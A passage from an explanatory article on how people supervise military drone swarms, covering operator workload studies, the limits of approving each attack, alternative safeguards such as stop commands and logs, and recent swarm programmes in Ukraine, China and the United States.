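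|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.17 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 6.33 | 0.61 | 32.1 | About 482 |

With 15 drones, the average workload exceeded the Army's limit of 6.0 for Apache crews, and the pilots knew less about the drones' condition than they had with five. Yet the team inspected more than twice as many points. A commander who looked only at the inspection results would choose the larger fleet without noticing that the pilots knew less about it.

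The pilots adapted by leaving more to the software and stepping in when it raised an alert. One said that with a large fleet, "my priority is to keep everyone safe", which left little capacity to improve the plan. Six people are too few to establish a safe fleet size, but they had real flying experience, and their answers explain supervision better than workload ratings alone.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to turn a one-sentence request, such as checking houses for a fire, into routes for several drones. The system found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions, but it also sent back a median of 37 images per mission, many of which did not show the incident. In the wildfire searches, the median share of correct images was 57 percent.

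At 30 seconds per image, checking 37 images would take a person more than 18 minutes, while the simulated flight with three drones lasted about six and a half. A one-sentence instruction had saved the operator from planning routes but left them with a longer job afterwards. Someone checking the images would also have missed some failures, because in five of the 11 failed missions the system never sent a drone near the incident.

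Too little work can also be a problem. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), an earlier study of people supervising drones, found that workload never approached overload and was occasionally low enough to count as underload. A supervisor who has had nothing to do for an hour may be slow to notice when the swarm needs help.

### The arithmetic of approval

The simplest way to keep a human in the loop is to require each drone to get approval before it does anything important. Suppose each drone in a swarm sends one request every ten minutes, and one person has to answer them all.

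| Drones | Requests in ten minutes | Time for each | People needed if each decision takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60 seconds | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 seconds | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 12 seconds | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 6 seconds | 5 |

With 100 drones, the person has six seconds for each request. If a sound decision takes 30 seconds, they can serve at most 20 drones, working without a pause. In the studies Cummings and Mitchell cited, operators did worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the number to 14 drones.

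A person supervising 100 drones who spent 30 seconds on each request would answer 20 in the first ten minutes and leave 80 waiting. After an hour, 480 would be waiting, and most would concern scenes that had since changed. To keep up, the person would have to answer each request in six seconds, which is rarely long enough to compare a label with a picture. Because people readily accept a machine's suggestions, they would probably approve nearly everything at that pace.

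Requests would also tend to arrive together. If ten drones detected the same convoy and each sent a request about a different truck, the last answer would come after five minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and a search with few targets might produce one request an hour. But an official who promises that a person will approve each attack should be able to state the expected number of requests and the time for each.

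### What can replace case-by-case approval

As with a single drone, a commander can limit in advance where and when a swarm operates. They can also limit the types of target and the number of attacks, approve a group of targets in one decision, ask for alerts only when something unusual happens, and keep the ability to stop the swarm. Records let investigators review the mission afterwards. Each safeguard has a different weakness.

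| Safeguard | If the link fails | If the group behaves unexpectedly | If the scene changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on place, time, target type and number | Still works if each drone carries the limits | Contains the harm, unless drones lose count of a shared limit | Covers only changes that somebody foresaw |
| Approval by group | The approval may go out of date | Several drones may attack the same target | Civilians may join the group after the approval |
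| Alerts for exceptions | No alert arrives | Works if software recognises the behaviour as unusual | Works if software notices the change |
| Stop command | Does not reach every drone | Stops the drones that receive it | Works if the supervisor learns of the change in time |
| Records | Survive if each drone stores its own and somebody recovers it | Can show what went wrong | Help investigators but protect nobody at the time |

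Limits are the most dependable of these because a drone can apply them without contacting anyone. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a related design in which fixed rules check every consequential action and can block it before it happens. Their company's software has coordinated 200 simulated aircraft, although the strongest evidence for it comes from engineering and space operations. However, a rule can fail when the information it checks is wrong. For example, a rule that permits attacks only on tanks will not protect a bus that the drone has labelled as a tank.

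A limit on the number of attacks can be hard to enforce when drones lose contact with each other. Suppose a commander permits two attacks, and jamming splits the swarm in half. If neither half knows what the other has done, each may carry out two attacks, making four in all. The commander could avoid this by giving permission to two particular drones before launch, but then the others could not take over if those two failed.

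Approving targets as a group saves time when they belong together. A commander might approve an attack on a column of ten tanks in one minute, while ten separate decisions would take five. But one mistake about the column leads to ten mistaken attacks. The Pentagon's directive allows approval of a specific group, so the commander also needs to decide what happens if the tanks scatter and mix with other vehicles.

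Alerts would reduce the number of decisions most, and the pilots in the FleetScape study were already starting to work this way. But a display with no alerts may mean that all is well, that the software has missed a problem or that the link has failed. The display should show when it last received a signal from each drone, so that a supervisor does not assume all is well just because there are no alerts.

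A stop command needs as much testing as an attack, because "stop" could mean hover, land, return or hold fire. The Raytheon team's small drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so they could not hover for long. If all the drones returned at once, they could get in each other's way over the landing area. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that robots blocked one another more often on 16 November as the commander issued more orders. A supervisor who sends more commands to a disordered swarm may therefore make the disorder worse.

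A stop command may not reach every drone, so permission to attack should expire after a few minutes unless someone renews it. If a stop command reached only 95 of 100 drones, the other five would still hold their fire once their permission expired. A shorter period would make the swarm safer after a lost link, but it would also let an enemy end the attack sooner by jamming the link.

Records from the OFFSET trials were incomplete even though nobody was trying to destroy them. During the last shift, the log did not show which of the two commanders had issued each order, and it was missing some orders from the prepared plan. Robots that lost contact also left gaps in the records. Investigators of a mistaken attack would need each drone to keep its own copy of the limits, images and orders it had at the time.

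### Whether oversight remains real

These safeguards arguably move human judgement earlier without weakening it. The usual defence of advance limits is that planners have more time and legal advice than an operator. This argument is stronger for a swarm whose supervisor has six seconds for each request. One OFFSET commander found that running a prepared plan took little work because most of the decisions had been made before it began.

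The same commander said the drawback was that the plan offered no real way to make changes when new threats or information appeared, so the commander had to issue separate orders. A person in this position can hold full authority over a swarm and still have little influence on what it does next. If they cannot see individual drones, do not know why the software chose a target and have never refused a plan, their approval is probably nominal.

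Military pressure is likely to push in that direction because larger swarms cover more ground, even though the six pilots' results suggest that their supervisors understand less. Each increase in size may look reasonable because the previous one caused no visible problem. Human judgement can then shrink to approving the mission at the start, without anyone deciding to remove it.

Whether early decisions are enough depends on what the limits allow. A commander can judge this by considering the worst thing the swarm could do within those limits. An unarmed swarm searching open water might waste fuel or miss a ship, which the commander may well accept. For a swarm allowed to attack any military truck in a town for an hour, the worst outcomes might include firing at a truck full of prisoners. If the commander would not approve that attack, the limits are too loose to replace a later decision.

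Testers can check this before a swarm enters combat. They could secretly change the scene after the commander approves a plan, for example by moving civilians into the area, and record whether anyone notices and stops the swarm in time. They should also give commanders some plans that ought to be rejected. Passing these tests would be better evidence of human control than having a button marked "approve".

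### Military swarms in 2026

Ukraine offers the clearest public example of small swarms in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from a local company, Swarmer, more than 100 times. Attacks typically involved three drones, and sometimes as many as eight. The drones could time their strikes among themselves. These figures are over a year old, so Ukrainian forces may be using larger groups now.

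At the rate in the illustration, eight drones would send eight approval requests in ten minutes, and a person spending 30 seconds on each would need four minutes to answer them. Workload alone is therefore a poor reason to give up approving individual attacks with swarms of this size. Jamming is a stronger reason, because it can stop a drone's requests from reaching its supervisor.

China has shown larger groups, but public demonstrations are weak evidence of what its units can use in war. In 2017 the state-owned company CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in a test. A military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included several new types of uncrewed combat aircraft, but it did not show whether they can coordinate or how people would supervise them.

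The United States has demonstrated larger drone swarms than any it is known to have used in combat. In October 2016, three Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 tiny Perdix drones over California, and the drones flew in formation and made decisions collectively. The launched effects the Army is now buying could eventually work in swarms too.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. One of its most useful early jobs would be to settle what "stop" means and what every drone must record, before the services buy swarms that differ on both.
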